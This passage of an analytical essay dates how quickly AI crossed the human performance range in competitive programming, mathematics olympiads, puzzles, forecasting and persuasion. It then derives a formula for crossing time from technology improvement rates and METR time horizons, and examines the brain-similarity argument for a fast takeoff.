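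A narrow range can't fully explain the ImageNet result, though. Even if a dedicated human sorter could have halved the annotator's error rate, the crossing would still have taken only about five years from AlexNet, since programs reached that level in 2017 by Ellis's dating.

Deep learning is a plausible reason for the remaining difference, since AlexNet and its successors relied on it. But the ImageNet contest had begun only two years before AlexNet, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the new competition. The record for detecting diabetic retinopathy is longer. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 172 for the 1996 program, 166 for the program from earlier in 2016 and 191 for Google's deep-learning program, compared with 177 for the average ophthalmologist. Progress seems to have stalled for two decades and then jumped past the experts, though the studies used different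 photographs, so harder tests may have hidden some of the earlier improvement.

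## Language models on programming, mathematics, puzzles and forecasting

AlphaGo could only play Go, but a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can attempt almost any task that can be described in writing. The same model may write code better than any person and do another job at a beginner's level, so we still have to date its milestones separately for each task.

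Competitive programming has the best records, because human contestants had ratings before any language model took part. The records in mathematics cover only the top of the human range, and there are only a few comparisons between models and humans in forecasting and persuasion.

### Ratings in competitive programming

Contestants in a programming competition get several problems and write a program to solve each one. A typical problem is to take two strings of zeros and ones, up to a million digits long, and find the fewest digits that must change in the shorter string for it to appear inside the longer one. The program has three seconds to answer, and an automatic judge runs it on hidden test cases.

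The website Codeforces rates its contestants with a version of the Elo system. The chance that contestant A finishes ahead of contestant B is

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

so a lead of 400 points gives A a 91 percent chance. To rate a model, researchers give it the problems from past contests, work out where it would have placed, and find the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish there.

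Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, collected the ratings of Codeforces users in November 2024. The median was 1073, the 90th percentile 1603, the 99th percentile 2157 and the highest rating 4009. The table places six AI systems on this scale. AlphaCode came from DeepMind and the others from OpenAI, which published their ratings in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

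| System | Date | Rating | Percentile among all rated users | Percentile given by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February 2022 | 1238 | 61 | 46 or 72 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 808 | 31 | 11 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 1258 | 63 | 62 |
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 2214 | Over 99 | 98 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 1673 | 92 | 89 |
| o3, early version | December 2024 | 2724 | Over 99 | 99.8 |

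AlphaCode's ranking among human programmers depends on the comparison group. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) gives its average place in ten contests as the top 54.3 percent, slightly worse than the median entrant. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reports that its estimated rating put it in the top 28 percent of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Among everyone with a rating in 2024, it would have been in the top 39 percent.

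The choice of contest matters even more. *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code* (2024) found that GPT-4 placed above the 90th percentile in 18 of 26 contests on two other websites, LeetCode and GeeksforGeeks. GPT-4o, a later model, reached only the 11th percentile on Codeforces, according to OpenAI. LeetCode results would therefore suggest that models had almost crossed the human range when they were still near the bottom of it on Codeforces.

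AlphaCode was two years older than GPT-4o but stronger, because it wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem and submitted the ten most promising. OpenAI's later models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. They learned to reason at length before answering and to test their own code. For example, o3 often wrote both a simple, slow program and a fast one, then checked that they gave the same results.

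### How close o3 was to the top

OpenAI's models gained 1,916 rating points on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, in the roughly seven months between GPT-4o and o3. Chess programs took 49 years to gain 2,051 points, from a beginner's rating of 800 to Kasparov's record. A given lead in points means nearly the same chance of winning in both rating systems, so the comparison is fair. However, the human range is wider on Codeforces than in chess, and o3 had not reached the top of it.

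o3 was rated above 99.8 percent of competitors, but its rating was only 56 percent of the way from the median user's to the best user's. It was 1,285 points below the best user, and the rating formula gives it about one chance in 1,600 of finishing ahead of that user in a contest. OpenAI acknowledged that the best competitors remained much stronger and solved more than 85 percent of the problems.

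OpenAI also had to decide how to score o3's speed, because faster solutions earn more points and a model can work on every problem at once. It gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts, which probably made its rating lower than its real speed would have. But o3 could make ten submissions per problem and learn whether each passed the full set of tests, while people see only preliminary results during a contest.

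*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower ratings under stricter conditions. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2,116 without being able to run code or search the web, compared with reported ratings above 2,700 for models with such tools. It solved 53 percent of medium problems at the first attempt and none of the hard ones, which more than 99.9 percent of human participants fail to solve.

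Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes solutions to old contest problems, so a model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Zheng and colleagues designed their study partly to avoid this leakage, and collected problems during live contests, before anyone had posted solutions. The models still did best where a contestant could assemble the answer from well-known pieces of code. On problems that required a new insight, most models had ratings below 1500.

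### Passing the best programmers

Live contests remove most of the doubt about whether problems leaked into the training data, because the problems are new to everyone. Their results also show, year by year, how models crossed the last part of the human range.

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. OpenAI's o1-ioi took part under contest conditions in 2024 and scored 213, at the 49th percentile. It wrote thousands of candidate programs but could submit only 50 for each problem, the same limit as the students. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000, the score rose to 362, just enough for a gold medal, which shows that the system could already write much better programs than it could identify.

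In 2025 another OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). In 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models beat all of them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27 and a gold medal required 361.12. The system wrote 200 programs for each problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to write the next batch. It did this four times, then wrote 1,000 programs for the last round.

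The organisers of the Olympiad did not supervise this run, and the system used up to 760 processors. Ficek and colleagues accept that the system and the students had equal time and submissions but not equal resources. When they repeated the contest five times with a simpler version of the system, the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was below the best student's score, so the simpler version wasn't clearly better than the best human, though its average was 23 points higher.

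The best programmer in the world is also unlikely to be a secondary-school student. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 World Finals, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, which would have put it in first place, according to The Decoder. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last one, which no human team solved, on its ninth submission.

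The strongest evidence comes from the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which invites the best competitors of any age. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the division for open-ended problems, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the other division, which requires exact solutions to mathematical problems, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

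A year later, OpenAI's system won both divisions. It solved all five mathematical problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, and scored 8,300 points, while the best finalist scored 4,300. The system needed about three hours for one of the hardest, which suggests the problems were near the limit of what it could do. Borys Minaiev, who works on these models at OpenAI, said the models couldn't have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

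OpenAI sponsored the event, and a single contest is as weak a basis for a rating as Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov. But the system won by a far larger margin than Deep Blue did, and it had no internet access. Given this result and the ICPC result, July 2026 is a reasonable date for when AI surpassed the best human at competitive programming.

The start of the crossing is harder to date. AlphaCode was already close to a typical competitor in February 2022, so progress from typical to best took about four and a half years. If OpenAI's Codex, which wrote short Python programs in 2021, was at a beginner's level, the whole crossing took about five years. It took just over two years if we count only general-purpose models and start from GPT-4o's score of 808, but that excludes AlphaCode only because it was a specialised system.

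Other developers soon reached gold-medal level. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a small model that runs on far less hardware and scored at this level on the 2025 problems from the two programming contests and the mathematics Olympiad. The test took place months after the contests, when the solutions were public, so it is weaker evidence than a live result.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, worth 42 points in total, for contestants under 20. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the problems, enough for a silver medal, but it took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours. In 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level, but five contestants did better, with perfect scores.

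In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed a perfect score at a top maths contest, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants got one. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to answer within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that nobody helped its model and that the organisers marked the answers. Deedy Das, an American investor, reported that four other models also scored a perfect 42 on the same problems in his own test.

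AI therefore went from a silver medal to matching the best contestants in two years. It can't score higher on this test, because the maximum score is 42. A model that could barely solve the six problems would get the same mark as one that could solve problems ten times as hard.

These two years cover only a small part of the human range in mathematics. Countries choose their contestants through several rounds of competition, so even the weakest are far beyond a beginner, and a silver medallist is better than most contestants. At the other end, the best adult mathematicians don't take part, and they work on different problems, which may take years and may have no solution.

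### Puzzles designed to be hard for AI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that need little specialised knowledge. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, gave the second version to members of the public. They averaged 60 percent, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts.

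The top AI score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 84.6 percent in February 2026, well above the average person's score. But 84.6 percent could still be within the human range. Between them, people solved every puzzle, so a very good solver might get nearly all of them right.

The short time also reflects how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. It wanted tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, so the models of the day were bound to start near zero. In spring 2025, o3 scored 3.0 percent on the second version but 53 percent on the first, which had been available since 2019. AI's progress on puzzles of this kind could therefore be timed at nine months or seven years, depending on whether the count starts with the newer puzzles or the older ones.

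In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the third version of its test, in which the solver has to work out the rules and goal of a small video game. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored about 0.5 percent at first, but in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The same model scored 99.9 percent when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own method for managing the model's working notes. Whether AI has finished crossing the human range on this test depends on whether that software counts as part of the machine, much as AlphaStar's standing depended on how much of the map it could see.

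### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasters give a probability for an event, such as a government falling before June, and wait to see what happens. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because some events are much easier to predict than others.

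Superforecasters, people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments, are at the top of the human range. When Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced a test called ForecastBench in 2024, superforecasters were significantly more accurate than the best language model. The models that won at AtCoder are two years newer, so this result shows only that AI had not passed the top of the human range in forecasting by 2024.

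Leakage is no problem if the questions are about the future, since the answers don't exist yet. But the results come slowly. If a new model answers questions about the next twelve months, its developers may have replaced it by the time it can be fully scored.

Persuasion has no agreed scale, so researchers compare how many people change their minds or actions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Debaters and canvassers are a sensible choice for the top of the human range, though other researchers might choose salespeople or preachers.

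If the result holds up, AI had finished crossing the human range in these kinds of persuasion by June 2026. No comparable test shows when AI was at a beginner's level, so the end of the crossing is much easier to date than the start, as with the cotton gin.

### Contests and jobs

A programming contest problem specifies exactly what the program should do, and the judge reports within moments whether it works. A working programmer often has to find out what the customer wants, change code that other people wrote, and decide when the result is good enough. Someone can be excellent at contests but ordinary at this work.

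OpenAI's own figures suggest that progress in programming contests overstates progress on the job. The Codeforces rating rose from 1258 for o1-preview to 1673 for o1, enough to pass more than a quarter of competitors. On a set of 65 larger programming tasks meant to resemble a developer's work, the share solved at the first attempt rose by only three percentage points, to 64 percent. The two scales measure different things, so we can't say how much slower progress was on the larger tasks.

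Open-ended research is harder still, because nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave the questions behind two unpublished papers to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers judged the agents' results and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and other experts might have been more generous, but the study gives no evidence that AI has passed even a typical researcher at this work.

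Robots also haven't finished crossing the human range in dexterous manipulation, which means handling objects with something like a person's skill. AI Impacts listed this crossing as incomplete in 2015. If robots were at a beginner's level then, the crossing has lasted at least eleven years, more than twice as long as the one in competitive programming. That start date is doubtful, because no contest or rating shows when a robot first matched a beginner across the many tasks people do with their hands.

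Leaving out tasks where AI has not finished crossing the human range would make its progress seem faster than it is. Programming and mathematics contests have answers that a judge can check, so developers can train models on them and everyone can see when a model wins. AI may take longer to cross the human range in work that is harder to check, and observers will certainly take longer to determine when it has done so.

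### Comparison with the crossings in games

Competitive programming is the only case here with dated results from roughly typical performance to the best. AI took about four and a half years to go from the level of a typical competitor to beyond the best one, compared with at least 22 years in chess. The difference would remain even if the true start was a year or two later because Codex was below a beginner's level, or if the end should be a second AtCoder victory.

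The mathematics result is weaker evidence of rapid progress. AI took two years to go from a silver medal to a perfect score, whereas Go programs crossed the top of the human range in about six months.

The date of a crossing may predict its length better than the subject does. Whether the task is a game doesn't seem to explain the contrast either. ImageNet took two to five years, about the same as competitive programming, and Go programs passed the best player less than three years after deep learning arrived. All three crossings finished after 2012, used methods that learn from examples, and were funded by large companies. Language models also learn from text written by people, which may affect how they move through the human range.

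The comparison is very different if we count from the first program that attempted the task. In 1959 Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM had a program that proved theorems in school geometry. In 1969 Richard Waldinger and Richard Lee described PROW, a program that wrote small programs from a logical description of what they should do. The table compares the two ways of counting.

| Task | First attempt | Years from first attempt to surpassing the best | Years from beginner to surpassing the best |
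|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | 1951 | 43 | 33–38 |
| Go | 1968 | 49 | Over 30 |
| Chess | 1951 | 55 | 49 |
| Competitive programming | 1969 | 57 | About 5 |
| Mathematics contests | 1959 | 67 to draw level | Unknown, with 2 from silver medal to perfect score |

By the first count, programming took slightly longer than chess, and mathematics took longer still. These early programs handled a much narrower task than those in today's contests, so it is debatable whether they attempted the same thing. But starting from AlphaCode would leave out half a century in which researchers tried to make machines write programs and the results remained below a beginner's level.

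Chess programs got through that early stage in about six years. In programming, almost all the waiting came before machines were any use. The five-year figure is therefore a guide only for tasks that AI can already do at a beginner's level. AI could remain unable to do other tasks for decades, even if it crosses the human range quickly once it starts.

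## How to turn a rate of progress into a crossing time

Machines took about five years to cross the human range in competitive programming and about fifty in chess. A crossing can be short because the range is narrow or because the machine improves quickly. A simple formula separates these two causes and can also be used to estimate how long a crossing that has just begun will take, if someone has measured the width of the range and the rate of progress on the same scale.

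### The formula

Suppose the best human is R times as good as a beginner on a ratio scale, and a machine at beginner level improves by a share g each year. After one year the machine is (1 + g) times as good as the beginner, and after T years it is (1 + g)^T times as good. It draws level with the best human when

(1 + g)^T = R

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the crossing time in years:

T = ln(R) / ln(1 + g)

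| Improvement per year | R = 2 | R = 4 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 70 | 116 |
| 5% | 14 | 28 | 47 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

The crossing time depends on how many times the machine has to double its performance, so it grows slowly as the range widens. Raising R from 2 to 10, a fivefold increase, makes the crossing only 3.3 times as long. Errors in g usually change the estimate more than errors in R. If the true rate is 10 percent instead of 5, every crossing takes about half as long, whereas getting R wrong by a factor of two adds or removes only one doubling.

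On a scale without a true zero, such as Elo ratings, we have to use differences. If the best human is D points above a beginner and the machine gains a points a year, then

T = D / a

Chess programs gained about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006. Kasparov's record rating was 2,051 points above beginner level, and dividing that by 43 gives a crossing time of about 48 years. The actual crossing took 49 years, but the close match doesn't test the formula, because the rate comes from the same ratings.

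The two versions of the formula are closely related. Under Codeforces's rating formula, each 43-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by 1.28, so a steady gain in points is a steady percentage gain in odds.

If the human record is also rising, the gap closes at the machine's rate of improvement minus the human rate. This hardly matters in chess, because the human record rose by only about 2.4 rating points a year between Fischer's peak in 1972 and Carlsen's in 2014.

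### Measured rates of improvement

Most studies of technological progress report a continuous rate, k, instead of g. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) defines k so that performance after t years is e^(kt) times its starting value. The crossing time is then ln(R) / k. For slow technologies k and g are nearly equal, but for fast ones g is much larger. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports measured rates of 3 to 65 percent a year, and a continuous rate of 65 percent means that performance grows by 92 percent in a year.

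Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, asked how much 14 technologies improved in thirty years, which he took to be an inventor's working life. Mechanical clocks roughly doubled in accuracy every thirty years from 1400 to 1920. Between 1926 and 1957, the maximum height of liquid-fuelled rockets grew at a rate that would multiply it by about 800 in thirty years. Lienhard concluded that each technology keeps its own rate of improvement once established, and that technologies begun after the 1830s improved faster the later they started.

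Lienhard extrapolated that devices invented in the late 1970s should improve by a factor of 2.7 every eight months. Later measurements don't support this, since the fastest technology in the next set of performance data, optical telecommunications, took about eighteen months to improve that much. Lienhard had also left out measures that he thought nobody was strongly motivated to improve, such as the height of buildings, so his sample probably overrepresents measures that improved quickly.

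For *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond collected the unit costs of 66 technologies, mostly chemicals, chosen mainly because data were available. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Leaving out the other 13 makes progress look faster than it was across all 66. One of those left out was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13 percent a year.

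Other researchers have measured performance directly, for example the energy a kilogram of battery can store. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found that exponential growth fitted the data well in all 28 fields it examined. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) lists the rates of improvement for those fields and two more, from 1.2 percent a year for hybrid corn to 65.1 percent for optical telecommunications.

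According to MIT News, the patents for these 30 fields make up less than 15 percent of the US total. Singh, Triulzi and Magee tried to cover the rest in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), which uses patents to estimate rates for 1,757 fields. The average estimated rate was 19.2 percent a year, but a few fast fields pulled it up. More than 60 percent of the fields were below 12.5 percent.

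The table compares these collections. The typical rates in the first three rows are medians of the rates each source lists, and the last two columns give the crossing time at the typical rate.

| Source | What it sampled | Typical rate k | Range of k | Years for R = 2 | Years for R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lienhard | 14 technologies, from clocks to printed circuits | About 7% | 2–91% | 10 | 33 |
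| Farmer and Lafond | Unit costs of 53 improving technologies | About 7% | 1–84% | 10 | 33 |
| Triulzi and Magee | Measured performance in 30 fields | About 15% | 1–65% | 5 | 15 |
| *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* | Estimates from patents in 1,757 fields | 19% (mean) | 2–229% | 4 | 12 |

Part of the difference between 7 and 15 percent comes from what the researchers counted as performance. For 3D printing, Triulzi and Magee multiply printing speed by the volume a machine can build, then divide by the layer thickness and the machine's size and cost. This combined measure improved by about 38 percent a year, but an average improvement of less than 8 percent in each of its five parts would produce that. If 38 percent goes into the formula, the human range has to be measured on the same combined scale. Using a ratio of human speeds alone would give a crossing time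 that is far too short.

The measured rate also depends on the years covered. DNA sequencing improved at 84 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data and 29 percent in Triulzi and Magee's, whose series ends in 2004. For R = 10, the crossing time is less than three years at the higher rate and almost eight at the lower one. The two sources give similar rates for solar panels, about 10 percent a year.

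The estimates from patents need more caution. Triulzi and Magee tested a similar method on fields with measured rates, and for electronic computation it gave 102 percent a year when the measured rate was 33 percent. For genome sequencing, its estimate was less than half the measured rate. The 1,757 estimates are useful for showing that most technologies improve slowly, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on a single estimate for a particular machine.

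### A test on steam carriages

None of these collections was built to study people, but Lienhard's figures for land transport include speeds close to human running speeds. He writes that the first steam cars were no faster than a comfortable walk, about a beginner's pace over a mile. Murdoch's steam car of 1784 reached 6 to 8 miles an hour, and Trevithick's of 1803 reached 17. A four-minute mile is 15 miles an hour, so steam cars went from a modest jogging pace to faster than the best milers in at most 19 years.

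Over the following century and a half, the speed record for land vehicles rose by about 2 percent a year. At that rate, going from 7 miles an hour to 15 would have taken 37 years, about twice as long as it actually took. The estimate is too long because the early machines, which made the crossing, improved faster than the long-run average. The comparison is rough, since Murdoch's machine was a small model and a race over a full mile might have gone differently.

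### How uncertain the estimate is

A technology rarely improves by the same percentage every year, and one bad year can put it permanently behind its old trend. Farmer and Lafond describe progress as a random walk with a steady drift. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm of a forecast t years ahead is approximately

K × √(t + t²/m)

where K is the year-to-year scatter in the rate and m is the number of years of past data. The first term under the root comes from random shocks adding up. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it dominates once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back.

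They tested this by making 6,391 forecasts as if from many past dates, each using six years of data to predict up to 20 years ahead. The average squared error was about twice what the simple version predicts, because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast when predicting furthest ahead.

We can apply their method to a crossing. Suppose a machine is now as good as a beginner, and the best human is five times as good. Suppose also that the machine has improved as solar panels have, by 10 percent a year over 33 years, with a scatter of 15 percentage points. The formula gives a crossing time of 16 years. With the larger errors that Farmer and Lafond found, the machine has about a two-in-three chance of matching the best human between 9 and 33 years from now. A forecast of 16 years without that range would be nearly useless for planning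 a career.

The formula also assumes that progress depends on time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared this assumption with Wright's law, in which costs fall as manufacturers make more units. They tested both on 62 technologies, largely the same collection that Farmer and Lafond used later. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially with time. If production levelled off, Wright's law would predict slower progress and a longer crossing.

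### Why a time horizon doesn't fit the formula

The best-known rate of progress for AI comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The length of a task is how long it takes a skilled person, not how long it takes the model.

METR had people attempt most of its software and research tasks, which range from one second to sixteen hours, and gave each model eight tries at every task. It then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The curve's slope is about 0.6 on average, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which means that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. So a model with an eight-hour horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about an hour and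 a half.

Horizons on these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure no longer works for the strongest models.

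These rates can't go straight into the formula, which would give a crossing time of thirteen months for a doubling every four months and R = 10. A time horizon measures the length of tasks, but R has to compare people. A beginner might never finish a programming task that takes an expert one hour, while a mediocre programmer with enough patience might finish one that takes an expert a month. So we can't tell from a model's 16-hour horizon whether it is better than a typical programmer or worse than a good one.

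To use the formula, researchers would have to give beginners and top experts the same tasks under the same conditions and fit a horizon to each group. If beginners had a horizon of 10 minutes and the best experts had one of 160 hours, the range would be about ten doublings wide. A model whose horizon doubled every four months would cross it in about 3.3 years. Those two horizons are invented, and the real gap could be much larger or smaller.

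The doubling time also depends on the kind of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics contests, science questions and programming were doubling every two to six months in 2025. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double, and at that rate ten doublings would take more than sixteen years.

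Many of these task lengths are estimates. METR based the lengths for one set of mathematics problems on the times of a single researcher who attempted them. The measure fails for questions about videos, because models do almost as well on long videos as on short ones. METR also expects its tests to be easier for AI than real work is.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar limitation. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, on which differences are meaningful but ratios are not. The best model's score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* and *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and recent progress has been about 14 or 15 points a year. That rate could serve as *a* in the formula for additive scales, but the scores rank models and don't provide *D*, the distance from a human beginner to the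 best human. The index also averages over many skills, each with its own human range.

### Jumps in progress

AI Impacts measured each discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled. This amounts to using the crossing formula with the size of the jump in place of R. A ten-year jump multiplies performance by 1.63 if the earlier rate was 5 percent a year, and by almost 58 if it was 50 percent a year.

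With R = 2 and a rate of 5 percent a year, a machine would take 14 years to cross the human range, so a single jump equal to 14 years of progress would take it from beginner level to the level of the best human.

Jumps this large were rare in AI Impacts' collection of case studies, but some measures had several. The speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic jumped three times, each time by more than 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Columbus's second voyage in 1493 advanced it by 1,465 years, the first telegraph cable in 1858 by 2,085, and the second cable in 1866 by 1,335. The speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean had six discontinuities.

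Extrapolating from the speed of ships would not have predicted the telegraph. Large jumps are rare, so it makes sense to start from the formula, but a forecaster who knows that engineers are working on an entirely different method should allow some chance of a very short crossing. For example, it is better to forecast a 10 percent chance of a sudden crossing and a 90 percent chance of one near the trend than to give a single average, which might describe neither outcome.

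### When the formula fails

Exponential growth can't continue for long on a scale with a ceiling. Lienhard found that steam engines became 2.5 times as efficient every thirty years from the mid-eighteenth century until about 1850. If that rate had continued, they would have turned 76 percent of their fuel's energy into work by 1902 and passed the limit of 100 percent by about 1911. An advanced engine in 1902 actually achieved 26.8 percent.

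Image recognition has the same problem if we measure accuracy. The best programs on ImageNet went from 84.7 percent correct in 2012 to 95.5 percent in 2015, and the same yearly growth would have taken them past 100 percent little more than a year later. The error rate works better over this period. It fell by about a third each year, and at that rate, going from an untrained person's 19 percent to a trained person's 5.1 percent would take about 3.2 years. This method also fails near zero, where mislabelled photographs can make up much of the remaining error.

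Rates also change, as they did for calculation when electronic machines arrived. If the rate differs from year to year, we have to add up ln(1 + g) for each year until the total reaches ln(R), and nobody knows the future values of g. Chess programs gained about 31 rating points a year between 1957 and 1984, if the doubtful early rating is right. At that pace they would have reached Fischer's record of 2780 in about 2021. After 1984 they instead gained about 58 points a year, and they passed Kasparov's higher record in 2006.

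Progress can also stop. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identified 23 periods of progress in eleven data series, lasting 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which often lasted decades. It identified them by eye, so the exact counts mean little, but the pattern conflicts with Lienhard's claim that a technology's rate of progress stays the same. At 7 percent a year, a machine improves only about fourfold in 20 years, so it could easily hit a plateau while crossing a tenfold range.

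Some machines never spend time in the human range. Lienhard's record for aeroplanes begins with the Wright brothers in 1905, at 39.5 miles an hour, which is faster than anyone has ever run. An aeroplane has to move quickly through the air to stay up, so engineers could not have spent decades improving one that flew at a jogger's pace. The formula still gives a number of years for any R and g, but for aeroplanes that number doesn't correspond to any actual period of progress.

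## Whether the similarity of human brains implies a fast crossing

Aeroplanes skipped the human range because of how flight works. Some writers on AI expect machines to pass through the range of human intelligence almost as abruptly because of how brains are built. If they are right, the time machines took to cross the human range in chess or spinning is no use as a baseline for AI. Anyone who wants to use that baseline therefore has to assess this argument first.

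### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* makes the case with a diagram of intelligence that places the village idiot right next to Einstein. It points out that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that the genetic differences between them may be no more than "engine tweaks". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had seen the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he reserved that end of the line for minds such as a planet-sized brain.

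The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to Brundage's (2015) review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Bostrom thought the village idiot was probably closer to Einstein than Einstein would be to a superintelligent machine. In a TED talk quoted by CSER, a research centre that studies existential risk, he said most people picture the idiot at one end of a line and Einstein far off at the other, but he thought a different picture was truer from the point of view of AI.

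To get from these pictures to a forecast, we need four steps:

1. Human brains are nearly identical in design.
2. So very little design separates the least able person from the most able.
3. The effort of developing AI follows design distance, so the stretch between those two people takes little effort.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

Bostrom held the conclusion less firmly than this list suggests. Brundage quotes him writing that a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise to superhuman intelligence, "cannot be excluded".

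### How similar the brains are

The first premise is true if the comparison is with other animals, though Yudkowsky's list of brain parts is weak evidence for it. One reader pointed out in 2008 that a mouse has all those parts too. Evolutionary timescales are better evidence, since the differences between people and chimpanzees took far longer to evolve than the differences among people.

The second premise depends on what the line in the diagram measures. Anna Salamon, another reader of the 2008 essay, suggested that the line could measure either how much design work a mind requires or how much that mind can accomplish. On the first scale, the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is obviously much larger than any gap between people, but she found this less obvious on the second. Yudkowsky accepted that the two scales were different but said he expected them to diverge less than his readers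 did.

Similar designs can perform very differently. AI Impacts gives the example of runners, whose bodies have nearly identical designs although the worst are nowhere near as fast as the best. The second premise is therefore plausible only as a claim about design, and the argument needs the third premise to connect design with the work of building a machine.

### Rocket cars and broken parts

Grace disputes that connection in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. You are building your own car, which is still slower than all of them. Since the cars in the yard are so similar, you might expect yours to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles an hour.

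But a rocket car that crawls because its fuel tank is broken already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one. Grace estimates that making the broken rocket car fast would take an afternoon of tinkering, while making the home-made car fast would take two centuries. Similarly, the cleverest people may be better copies of a design that everyone shares, and an engineer whose machine matches the least able person doesn't have that design.

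She adds a more extreme case. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the performance level of a dead person long ago and did not then quickly surpass living people.

Her next point is that people would differ in ability however hard it was to improve a brain. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes some of the old ones. The number people carry settles where the two balance:

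new mutations per person = mutations carried × share removed in each generation

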